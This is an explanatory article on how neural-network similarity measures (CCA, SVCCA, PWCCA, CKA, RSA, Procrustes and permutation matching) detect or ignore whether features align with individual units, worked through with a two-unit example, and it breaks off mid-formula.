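# Measures of disentanglement and axis alignment in neural network representations

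## What it means for a feature to lie on an axis

Measures of disentanglement and axis alignment describe how a neural network distributes information across its individual neurons. A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into one list of numbers per layer and computes its answer from these lists. Two networks can hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons. In one network, one neuron may track an object's colour and another its position, while in the other network every neuron may respond to both. Some measures compare two networks, while others compare one network with properties of the input that the experimenter already knows.

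The question is older than artificial networks. Hubel and Wiesel found that many cells in the visual cortex of cats respond according to the orientation of an edge, and sensory neuroscientists went on to describe many brain regions one cell at a time. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) compares that approach with a more recent one, which developed alongside large-scale recordings and describes the activity of a whole population at once.

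### Units, tuning curves and directions

A unit is any single thing whose activity a researcher records: an artificial neuron, a channel of an image network, one entry of a compressed code (a latent dimension), or a small block of tissue in a brain scan (a voxel). A representation matrix contains a network's activity for a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout. When two networks are compared, their matrices are usually called X and Y.

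A column of the matrix holds one unit's response to every input and is called that unit's tuning curve. In physiology, the term usually means a graph of firing rate against something like orientation, but here the inputs need not lie on any scale, so the "curve" is just a list. A row holds the whole network's response to one input. A row with two entries is a point on a sheet of paper, and a row with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, with one coordinate axis per unit. A direction is any line in that space, and a weighted sum of the units' responses gives how far a point lies along it. An axis is a direction whose weights are zero for every unit but one.

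"Feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. A factor is a property of the input that can vary, such as position, colour or identity. A feature or factor lies on an axis when the direction that encodes it is the axis of a single unit.

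Colour in image autoencoders shows the difference between an axis and a direction. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and then rebuilds it. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a constant to one channel of the compressed grid at a time and looked at how the rebuilt picture changed. In autoencoders with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours, roughly red against green and blue against yellow. In the autoencoders inside the Stable Diffusion and FLUX image generators, which have between 4 and 32 channels, a single channel usually shifted a mixture of colours, and several channels could change the picture in the same way. Brightness and the two opponent colours were still present as directions, which Santamaria and colleagues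 recovered with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

### Two networks with the same information

Let *a* be a shape's position (+1 for right, −1 for left) and *b* its colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). All four combinations are equally common, so the two factors are independent. Network X has two units with activations *a* and *b*, while network Y has two units with activations (*a*+*b*)/√2 and (*a*−*b*)/√2.

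| Input | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shape on the right | +1 | +1 | +√2 | 0 |
| Blue shape on the right | +1 | −1 | 0 | +√2 |
| Red shape on the left | −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| Blue shape on the left | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Both factors are available in Y. The sum of its two units, divided by √2, is the position, and unit 1 minus unit 2, divided by √2, is the colour. A later layer that takes weighted sums can therefore compute the same things from either network. But only X has one factor per unit. When unit 1 of Y is zero, the shape is either blue and on the right or red and on the left, and unit 2 is needed to tell which.

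The four points of X are the corners of a square with its sides parallel to the axes, and the four points of Y are the corners of the same square rotated by 45 degrees. In both, neighbouring corners are 2 apart and opposite corners are 2√2 apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei state the general fact that tuning curves determine the geometry, meaning all the distances between responses, but not the other way round. The distances do not show whether a few selective units carry a distinction or many units share it.

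Each unit of Y is a weighted sum of the units of X, but each unit of X is also a weighted sum of the units of Y, so the algebra alone cannot show that Y is the mixed version. Something else has to single out *a* and *b* as the features. One candidate is independence. In X, one unit's value does not help predict the other's, whereas in Y, whenever one unit is active the other is exactly zero. Correlation would miss this dependence because the units of Y are uncorrelated. Another candidate is intuition about what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures.

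### Permutations, rotations and affine maps

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation never changes the score. Three families of transformations matter most, and each contains the one before it.

A permutation reorders the columns of the matrix, which renumbers the units but leaves each tuning curve unchanged. The numbering is usually arbitrary, so most measures don't depend on it.

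A rotation multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. It preserves every distance and angle between rows, but each new unit is in general a weighted mix of all the old ones. Network Y is XQ, where the rows of Q are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. This Q combines a 45-degree turn with a reflection, and "rotation" here includes reflections, such as flipping the sign of a unit. Permutation matrices are also orthogonal, as *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) points out, so a permutation is a rotation that does not mix units.

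An invertible affine map multiplies X by any invertible matrix and then adds the same constant row to every row. It can stretch and shear the points as well as turn them. For example, if the units are (*a*+*b*, *b*), position can still be recovered as unit 1 minus unit 2, but the square has become a parallelogram. A change of colour now moves the point by 2√2, while a change of position moves it by only 2. Invertible affine maps preserve what can be computed as a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, but they do not in general preserve distances.

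The larger the family of transformations a measure is invariant to, the less it can detect. Canonical correlation and the other popular tools for comparing networks are all invariant to rotations, and some are invariant to a much larger family.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives a reasonable argument for ignoring the axes of a representation, using a network of two purely linear layers, W₂W₁x. If a matrix O rotates the first layer's output and the second layer begins by applying the inverse of O, the network still computes the same function, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. If rotation leaves a network's behaviour unchanged in this way, an individual neuron carries no significant information. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, where O can be any invertible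 matrix, not just a rotation.

The argument holds only if nothing comes between the two layers. Most networks put a nonlinear function there and apply it to each unit separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Applied to X, it gives the rows (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still four different responses. Applied to Y, it gives (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The rotation was harmless before a linear layer, but with a ReLU it leaves the red and blue shapes on the left with the same response, so no later layer can separate them.

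Axes are privileged when the architecture, the training or the task makes them special, so that one could distinguish a randomly rotated representation from the original. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged axis makes features more likely to line up with single units but does not guarantee that they will.

### Shared, factor-aligned and readable axes

Claims that "the neurons mean something" often conflate several properties. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes convergence, the recurrence of the same axes in independent systems, from content, the match between an axis and an interpretable property, and treats the two as independent. Content is worth dividing further into whether an axis matches a factor on an experimenter's list and whether it makes sense to a person.

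Axes are shared when their tuning curves recur in separately trained networks or in different brains. Testing this requires two systems but no theory of what any unit means. Axes are factor-aligned when each corresponds to one known factor, which the experimenter has to specify beforehand. Strict disentanglement, in which each unit encodes at most one factor, is a form of factor alignment. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) defines disentanglement similarly, as single units that are sensitive to single factors and relatively insensitive to the rest. Axes are human-readable when a person can say what each unit responds to.

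Networks can share axes that are not aligned with the underlying factors, as in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE is an autoencoder that adds random noise to its compressed code during training. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) notes that rotating the code does not change the idealised training objective, but trained VAEs still settle on particular axes. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute this to the standard design, which, for convenience, gives each latent dimension its own independent noise. They proved that the latent dimensions of a simplified linear VAE line up with the principal components of the data.

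Now suppose each image has just two pixels, with brightness 2(*a*+*b*) and *a*−*b*. The pixels are uncorrelated and one has four times the variance of the other, so the principal components are the pixels themselves. By the theorem, every training run ends with one latent dimension for *a*+*b* and one for *a*−*b*, apart from order, sign and scale. The runs match perfectly, but every axis mixes position with colour.

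Real VAEs are not linear, and Zietlow and colleagues offer the theorem only as an intuition for them, but their experiments support the part about factors. They slightly changed each image in two standard collections of rendered images, dSprites and Shapes3D, without altering its factors. This shifted the local directions of greatest variance. The leading VAE methods then failed to put the factors on separate units, while a method of a different type did as well as before. Much of the VAE methods' earlier success had come from the factors happening to align with the variance in the original images.

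This matters for any attempt to use agreement between networks as a sign of disentanglement. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) ranks VAEs by how well their axes match those of other training runs. It assumes that disentangled representations are all alike and that entangled ones differ from one another. On the unaltered dSprites and 3D Shapes images, the ranking performed about as well as rankings that use factor labels. Models trained on the two-pixel images, however, would get the highest score for agreement and zero for disentanglement. The paper limits its assumption to "non-adversarial" data, which seems fair, but checking whether the assumption holds requires some knowledge of the factors.

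Their paper also shows why a readable axis can fail a test of factor alignment. Colour can be described by amounts of red, green and blue, or by hue and saturation. If the experimenter lists red, green and blue as the factors, a network with a unit that encodes only hue scores lower, although most people would find hue easier to understand. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding network that discovers an important chemical structure nobody yet has a concept for. Such a feature could lie on one axis and recur in every network, yet remain unreadable for years.

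### Why reading a network unit by unit needs special axes

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network works from its internal activity. In the simplest approach, researchers study one unit at a time. They find what activates the unit, name it, then silence it to see what information is lost. This works in network X, where silencing unit 1 erases position and leaves colour intact. In network Y, silencing unit 1 erases both position and colour for two of the four inputs and changes nothing for the other two. A researcher could describe that result accurately and still learn mostly about the choice of coordinates.

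De Varda and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on whether the axes are privileged. If the axes are arbitrary, studying single units reveals no more than studying random directions, so only methods that look for directions or larger subspaces make sense. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, are one such method. If the axes are privileged, single units are worth studying, and methods whose results don't change when the axes are rotated miss part of the structure.

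Even privileged axes may not represent one feature each, because a network can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition. In a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features that were rarely active together shared two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, but De Varda and colleagues reject the inference that the axes are therefore meaningless. A unit can respond to many things and still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the units would. A rotation test checks for this by computing a score on the original units and again after a random rotation. If the score stays the same, the original axes were not special for what it measures; if it falls, they were, even if no one can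 say what any single unit means.

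## What canonical correlation, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance measure and ignore

When two networks receive the same inputs, the rows of their representation matrices correspond because each row represents one input, but the columns represent units, which have no given correspondence between networks. Subtracting one matrix from the other is therefore meaningless, even if the networks are identical except for the order of their units. Canonical correlation, regression and Procrustes distance address this by finding transformations that best align the two networks' units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another, so they don't need to match units.

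In the formulas below, X has *n* rows (inputs) and *p* columns (units), and Y has *n* rows and at least *p* columns. The Frobenius norm, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Any matrix acts as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. Its singular values are the stretch factors, and the nuclear norm, ‖X‖⁎, is their sum.

### Canonical correlation

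Hotelling (1936) introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*. CCA finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next best pair whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has *p* pairs. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) derive the four-step calculation in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*.

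1. Centre the data by subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs.
2. Whiten each matrix. U = X(XᵀX)⁻¹ᐟ² has columns that are uncorrelated and of length 1, and V = Y(YᵀY)⁻¹ᐟ² does the same for Y.
3. Take the singular values of UᵀV, the cross-covariance of the whitened units up to a constant. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, each between 0 and 1.
4. Average them. The mean is ‖UᵀV‖⁎/*p*. Some researchers average the squares instead, which gives ‖UᵀV‖²/*p*.

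Whitening makes the third step work. For weight vectors w and s, the correlation between Xw and Ys is wᵀXᵀYs divided by the product of the lengths of Xw and Ys. After whitening, Ug and Vh have length 1 for any unit vectors g and h, so the denominator is 1. The remaining task is to find the g and h that maximize gᵀUᵀVh, and that maximum is the largest singular value of UᵀV.

In the two-unit example, network X has units (*a*, *b*) and network Y has units ((*a*+*b*)/√2, (*a*−*b*)/√2). Over the four inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal 4 times the identity, so whitening halves every number. Because Y = XQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, UᵀV is Q itself, whose singular values are all 1, so the CCA score is 1. Multiplying unit 1 of X by 10 doesn't change the score, because whitening then divides that unit by 20 instead of 2.

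Replacing X with XA, for any invertible matrix A, does not change the canonical correlations. Every weighted sum of X's units is also a weighted sum of XA's units, with different weights, so CCA searches the same candidates for correlated pairs. Centring removes any added constant, so CCA is invariant to all invertible affine maps. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes this geometrically. It treats a neuron as a vector of responses and a layer as the subspace that its neurons span. CCA compares these subspaces, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between them. CCA therefore does not distinguish between different sets of units that span the same subspace.

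### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

A plain average gives every canonical correlation the same weight, including those for directions along which the activations barely vary. Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore keeps only enough of each matrix's top principal components to explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on them.

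Only the CCA step of SVCCA is exactly invariant to affine transformations, although the abstract of the SVCCA paper describes the method as a whole that way. The truncation step depends on variance, which changes when a unit is rescaled. Suppose a third network has a single unit, *b*. CCA and SVCCA both give a score of 1 between X and this network, because X has a unit that matches it perfectly. If unit 1 of X is made ten times larger, however, it accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. SVCCA then keeps only *a* and discards *b*, so its score drops to 0, while the CCA score remains 1.

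Such a large effect takes a contrived example, but Raghu and colleagues noticed a mild version in their own plots. A batch normalisation layer rescales and shifts each unit, so CCA would score it as identical to the layer before it. The SVCCA score was slightly lower because the rescaling had changed which directions explained 99% of the variance. A rotation would not lower the score, because it rotates the principal components with the data and doesn't change their variances.

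Morcos and colleagues looked at how canonical correlations develop during training. Many continued to change long after the network's performance had levelled off, whereas the directions that settled early stayed put. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unsettled directions were probably noise, and proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives each correlation a weight instead of making a hard cut. Let hᵢ be the *i*-th weighted sum of X's units that CCA finds, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the tuning curve of unit *j*. Then

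αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

The weights come from only one of the two networks, so swapping the networks can change the score.

Because of the absolute values in its weights, PWCCA is not invariant to rotation. Suppose a network with units (*a*, *a*+*b*) is compared with one whose units are (*a*, *c*), where *c* is a third independent factor. The canonical correlations are 1, for *a*, and 0, for *b*. Since *a* appears in both of the first network's units and *b* in only one, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 and the score is 2/3. A 45-degree rotation turns the first network's units into (2*a*+*b*)/√2 and *b*/√2. The weights are now equal and the score is 1/2. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) lists PWCCA as not rotation-invariant for this reason. Klabunde and colleagues also list it as not permutation-invariant,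 but that seems to be a mistake, because reordering the units only reorders the terms of the sum.

This sensitivity is of little use for studying axes. When one representation is an exact rotation of the other, as X and Y are, all canonical correlations are 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights.

### Regression fit and linear CKA

A more direct approach is to predict each unit of X from a weighted sum of Y's units and report the fraction of X's total variance that the predictions explain:

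R² = ‖VᵀX‖² / ‖X‖², where V is the whitened Y.

Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA becomes this regression fit if one squares both the correlations and the dot products in the weights. The fit is asymmetric: any invertible affine map of Y leaves it unchanged, because regression can undo the map, but rescaling one unit of X can change it, because that changes the unit's share of the variance to be explained. In the two-unit example, the fit is perfect in both directions, even after the rescaling by 10.

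Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear CKA as a replacement for the CCA family. It starts from XXᵀ, an *n*-by-*n* table with the dot product of the network's responses to every pair of inputs. If two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, the entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ rise and fall together. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖².

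The right-hand side is the sum of squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y, so a comparison of inputs turns out to equal a comparison of units, with all pairs of units pooled together. Dividing by the value that each network gets with itself produces a score between 0 and 1:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Statisticians have known this quantity since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. Its relation to CCA is easiest to see from the principal components. Let uᵢ be the scores of the inputs on X's *i*-th principal component, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ the variance of that component, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

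mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / *p*

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Canonical correlation and CKA both add up squared overlaps between the principal components of two representations, but CKA weights each overlap by the variances of the two components. Its score therefore depends mostly on whether the representations agree on their high-variance components, and disagreement on low-variance ones hardly changes it.

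Linear CKA between X and Y is 1. Multiplying unit 1 of X by ten gives X's components variances of 100 and 1, while Y's two components both have variance 1. This lowers CKA to (100 + 1)/(√10,001 × √2), or about 0.71. Larger multipliers barely lower it further, because it approaches 1/√2 as X becomes practically one-dimensional and Y keeps two equal dimensions.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should fall when the scale of some directions changes. Separately trained networks develop similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction carries information that CCA discards. Training by gradient descent is also sensitive to scale. But multiplying a ReLU unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied such rescalings to pretrained image networks. The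 scores of all eight similarity measures that returned a value changed at least slightly, whereas a raw CCA score would have stayed the same.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single units must ignore every invertible linear map, and so has the same invariance as CCA. This follows because every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation.

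### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where the "units" may be neurons in a monkey and voxels in a person. *Representational geometry* notes that matching the voxels of two brains, or neurons with the units of a model, is difficult and generally requires a separate data set. RSA avoids this by describing each system with a representational dissimilarity matrix, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines as a square, symmetric table with one row and one column per stimulus. Each entry is the dissimilarity between the responses to two stimuli, and the diagonal is zero. The RSA score is the correlation between the entries above the diagonal in one table and the corresponding entries in the other. Researchers usually use Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities.

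"Dissimilarity" can mean several things, and the invariances of RSA depend on the choice. *Representational models* derives two common options from G = XXᵀ, leaving aside a division by the number of units:

squared Euclidean distance = Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ

cosine distance = 1 − Gᵢₖ / √(GᵢᵢGₖₖ).

A rotation doesn't change G, so it doesn't change either distance. In the two-unit example, X and Y have the same Euclidean distances, so the RSA score is 1. After unit 1 is rescaled, a change of colour still moves the response by 2, but a change of position moves it by 20, and the Spearman score drops to 0.87.

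The exception is Pearson correlation, the dissimilarity that RSA's inventors used in 2008. *Hierarchical Reconfiguration of Neurocognitive Task Set Representations Mediates Cognitive Flexibility*, a brain-imaging study, gives correlation distance as cosine distance computed after subtracting each response pattern's mean over voxels. In a network, this means subtracting each input's mean over the units, whereas centring subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs.

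Subtracting the mean over units removes the diagonal direction in activity space along which all units increase equally. The direction of that diagonal depends on the axes. In network X, the mean over the two units is (*a*+*b*)/2, so the subtraction leaves only *a*−*b*. A red shape on the right and a blue shape on the left both end up at zero, so their correlations with other inputs are undefined. In network Y, the mean is *a*/√2, so the subtraction removes position and leaves colour, and a red shape on the right and a red shape on the left have a correlation of exactly 1. The two networks have the same geometry, but their Pearson dissimilarities have almost nothing in common. If unit 1 of X is ten times larger, every correlation is defined, but the mismatch remains. Two inputs to the rescaled X have a dissimilarity of 0 if they share a position and 2 if they do not, while in Y the same holds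 for colour, which gives a Spearman score of −0.5.

The effect is largest with two units. In a layer of a thousand units, the diagonal is only one direction out of a thousand, and the size of the effect depends on how much of the activity lies along it. That share can be large because ReLU outputs are never negative. Klabunde and colleagues mark RSA in its default form as not rotation-invariant, but others overlook this. *NeuroLens* (2026), which presents a method for long-term brain recordings, describes RSA as invariant to rotations even though it builds its dissimilarity matrices from Pearson correlations.

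Pearson RSA is also unsuitable for detecting special axes. With three or more units, rotations that hold the diagonal fixed can thoroughly mix the units without changing the score.

### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance rotates one cloud of points onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations Q.

If the networks differ in width, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. The minimum has a closed form, with a short proof in the *Supplementary Information* to the shape-metrics paper discussed below. Expanding the square gives

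‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

so the best Q is the one with the largest trace. Write XᵀY as ASBᵀ, where A and B are rotations and S has the singular values σᵢ on its diagonal. Then tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(SZ) = Σᵢ σᵢZᵢᵢ, where Z = BᵀQA is again a rotation. No entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when Z is the identity, and the maximum is the sum of the singular values. Hence

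d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖⁎.

For X and Y, both squared norms are 8. XᵀY is 4Q, whose singular values are 4 and 4, so the squared Procrustes distance is d² = 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. When unit 1 of X is ten times larger, the singular values are 40 and 4, so d² = 404 + 8 − 88 = 324 and the distance is 18. Much of that distance comes from the difference in overall scale. A version that ignores overall scale uses the angle whose cosine is ‖XᵀY‖⁎/(‖X‖·‖Y‖), which increases from 0 to about 39 degrees.

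Kornblith and colleagues note that Procrustes distance is closely related to CKA. Both depend on the singular values of XᵀY, but CKA sums their squares while Procrustes distance sums the values themselves, so CKA depends more heavily on the largest shared dimensions. CCA amounts to a Procrustes problem on whitened data. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) connects CCA and Procrustes distance through a parameter α that controls the strength of whitening. Setting α = 0 corresponds to CCA, and α = 1 corresponds to the scale-free Procrustes angle.

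Their main aim was to obtain distances that are metrics. A metric is symmetric, equals zero only for equivalent representations, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third network is never shorter than the direct route. The common scores don't meet all these conditions. Regression is not symmetric, and 1 minus the mean correlation, which researchers had been using as a distance for CCA, violates the triangle inequality. Suppose that each network has a single unit, and that the tuning curves of networks 1 and 2, and of 2 and 3, are 30 degrees apart, while those of 1 and 3 are 60 degrees apart. Each short step has a length of 1 − cos 30° = 0.13, so the detour totals about 0.27, but the direct distance is 1 − cos 60° = 0.50. The angle itself, the arccosine of the mean correlation, satisfies the triangle inequality.

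Williams and colleagues found violations in practice. Using 1 minus the score at α = 1, they found at least one for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image networks compared at their first layer. Standard RSA violated the inequality for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. Violations matter mostly to researchers who cluster or map large collections of networks, because many clustering algorithms have guarantees only for metrics. When Williams and colleagues clustered the brain regions with each version of the distance, the two trees were about 85% similar.

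Being a proper metric does not make a measure more sensitive to axes. These metrics treat two representations as equivalent if an allowed transformation relates them, so if rotations are allowed, a representation and its rotated copy count as the same point. But Williams and colleagues prove that a metric can be built this way from any group of distance-preserving transformations, so one can choose a smaller group. Allowing only permutations gives a metric that depends on individual tuning curves, and soft matching distance extends the idea to networks of different widths.

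For image networks, researchers must also choose what the rotation may mix. A convolutional layer applies each channel at every position in the image. If every combination of channel and position counts as a separate unit, a rotation can scramble the positions, and Williams and colleagues show that such a measure treats images with shuffled pixels as equivalent to intact ones. If the channels are the units and each position counts as a further input, the rotation mixes only channels. This choice also produces many more rows, which helps with the problem of too few inputs described below.

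### Why rotation leaves the scores unchanged

One short calculation covers nearly all of these measures. If X becomes XQ, then

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

because QQᵀ is the identity. It makes no difference whether one centres the data before or after rotating. So any score that depends on X only through XXᵀ is rotation-invariant, and it remains to check that the scores do.

- Linear CKA is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) divided by ‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖, since ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖XXᵀ‖ are equal.
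- Euclidean and cosine RSA use distances that come from the entries of XXᵀ.
- The regression fit of X is tr(VᵀXXᵀV)/tr(XXᵀ). When X is the predictor, only the subspace that its columns span matters, and the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with non-zero eigenvalues determine that subspace.
- CCA compares the same subspaces. SVCCA uses only the leading eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues of XXᵀ determine how many it keeps.
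- Procrustes distance needs ‖X‖², which is tr(XXᵀ), and the singular values of XᵀY, whose squares are the eigenvalues of YᵀXXᵀY.

Conversely, if two matrices of the same width have the same XXᵀ, one is a rotation of the other. XXᵀ therefore contains everything about a representation except its orientation relative to its units, so a rotation-invariant measure can depend only on XXᵀ.

### When units outnumber inputs

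A fully affine-invariant measure also generally gives every representation the same score if the layer has at least as many units as there are input examples. This was Kornblith and colleagues' main objection to CCA.

To prove this, let X and Y be *n*-by-*p* matrices of rank *n*, which requires *p* ≥ *n*. We can add *p* − *n* rows to each to form square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. For any third representation Z, an invariant measure *s* must satisfy *s*(X, Z) = *s*(XA, Z) = *s*(Y, Z). Since X and Y were arbitrary matrices of rank *n*, the score does not depend on them.

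In the two-unit example, for instance, centred responses to the four inputs can vary in only three independent ways: *a*, *b* and the product *ab*. A network whose units span all three can reproduce any centred tuning curve as a weighted sum, so its canonical correlations with every other network are 1, even when the other network's responses are random. Similarly, a regression model with as many free weights as data points can fit any data.

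Real layers often reach this regime. Some convolutional layers have more units than the whole training set has images, so Kornblith and colleagues note that a meaningful CCA score would need more examples than the network needed for training. Flexible alignments overfit even well before that point. Williams and colleagues found that metrics allowing more transformations need more inputs before their estimates stabilize. They recommend the usual remedy, partial whitening (α above 0), which makes the estimate more stable but gives up exact affine invariance.

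The theorem does not apply to rotation-invariant measures because a rotation, unlike a general A, preserves the distances between points. Small samples can still affect these measures. The ordinary estimate of CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs, and Klabunde and colleagues report a recommendation to use a corrected estimator, especially when units outnumber inputs.

### What a high score says about axes

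The table lists the invariances for centred data and the scores on the two-unit example. The last column compares Y with the version of X whose first unit is ten times larger. Reordering the units changes none of these scores.

| Measure | Rotation | Scaling all units equally | Any invertible affine map | X and Y | Rescaled X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant | 1 | 1 |
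| SVCCA | Invariant | Invariant | Only if the truncation keeps the same subspace | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Not invariant | Invariant | Not invariant | 1 | 1 |
| Regression fit | Invariant | Invariant | For the predicting network only | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Invariant | Invariant | Not invariant | 1 | 0.71 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Invariant | Invariant | Not invariant | 1 | 0.87 |
| RSA, Pearson across units | Not invariant | Invariant | Not invariant | Undefined | −0.5 |
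| Procrustes distance | Invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant | 0 | 18 |
| Procrustes angle | Invariant | Invariant | Not invariant | 0° | 39° |

A rotation-invariant score cannot by itself show that features lie on axes. A randomly rotated copy of a network gets the same score as the original, but its features will generally not lie on the axes. This limitation remains when the second network is replaced with a list of known factors. Linear CKA with the factor matrix (*a*, *b*) is 1 for both X and Y, although neither unit of Y carries a single factor. A rotation test on such a score is also uninformative, because the score does not change for any network.

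*Geometric Stability* (2026) gives a small example of a score that does depend on the axes. It uses four inputs and four units, which are in effect two copies of network X: (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*). The score splits the units into two halves and correlates the halves' dissimilarity matrices. In two of the three possible splits, each half contains one *a* and one *b*, and the correlation is 1. The third split separates the *a* units from the *b* units and gives −1/2. Rotating the representation onto its principal components and dropping the two with no variance loses no information, but it changes the split-half score. Linear CKA between the two versions is exactly 1, and RSA with cosine distances does not distinguish them.

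CCA also returns the directions it has paired, but these need not match the original units. Each canonical direction is a weighted sum that may involve every unit in the layer, and Raghu and colleagues state that SVCCA gives no special weight to directions that line up with neurons. When several canonical correlations are equal, the directions are not unique. For X and Y, both correlations are 1, so a program may correctly return *a* and *b*, *a*+*b* and *a*−*b*, or any other uncorrelated pair of mixtures.

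Raghu and colleagues tested how many neurons each SVCCA direction involves in an image classifier. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. When they kept the first 20 directions and tried to express them through only the 100 most relevant neurons, accuracy fell, and they inferred that each direction involves five or more neurons on average. This is decent evidence that the directions two networks share most strongly are not single neurons. Testing whether neurons describe the layer any better than arbitrary axes would require the same experiment on randomly rotated units.

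## Measures that match networks unit by unit

Replacing the best rotation in Procrustes distance with the best permutation gives a measure that depends on the axes. For two networks with N units each, Khosla and Williams call the result the one-to-one matching distance:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖, over all permutation matrices P.

In the two-unit example, where the Procrustes distance between X and Y is 0, only two permutations are possible. Every unit has a squared length of 4 over the four inputs, so the squared distance is 16 minus twice the sum of the partners' dot products. Pairing *a* with (*a*+*b*)/√2 and *b* with (*a*−*b*)/√2 gives dot products of 2√2 and −2√2, which cancel. The other pairing gives 2√2 for both pairs, so the squared distance is 16 − 8√2, or about 4.69, and the distance is about 2.16. Each unit of X then has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with its partner, compared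 with 1 for two networks with identical axes.

Permutations do not include sign flips. If X is compared with a network whose units are (−*a*, −*b*), pairing each unit with its own negative gives correlations of −1, and the other pairing gives 0. The best average is therefore 0, worse than the 0.71 for the thoroughly mixed network Y. This hardly matters for ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, but it does matter for the latent dimensions of a VAE, which have no preferred sign. Using the absolute value of each correlation avoids the problem.

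### Finding the best permutation

Twenty units already allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations, so trying them all is hopeless. Fortunately, the squared distance is a sum with one term per pair of partners. Let Pᵢⱼ be 1 if unit *i* of X and unit *j* of Y are partners, and 0 otherwise. The squared distance is then

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

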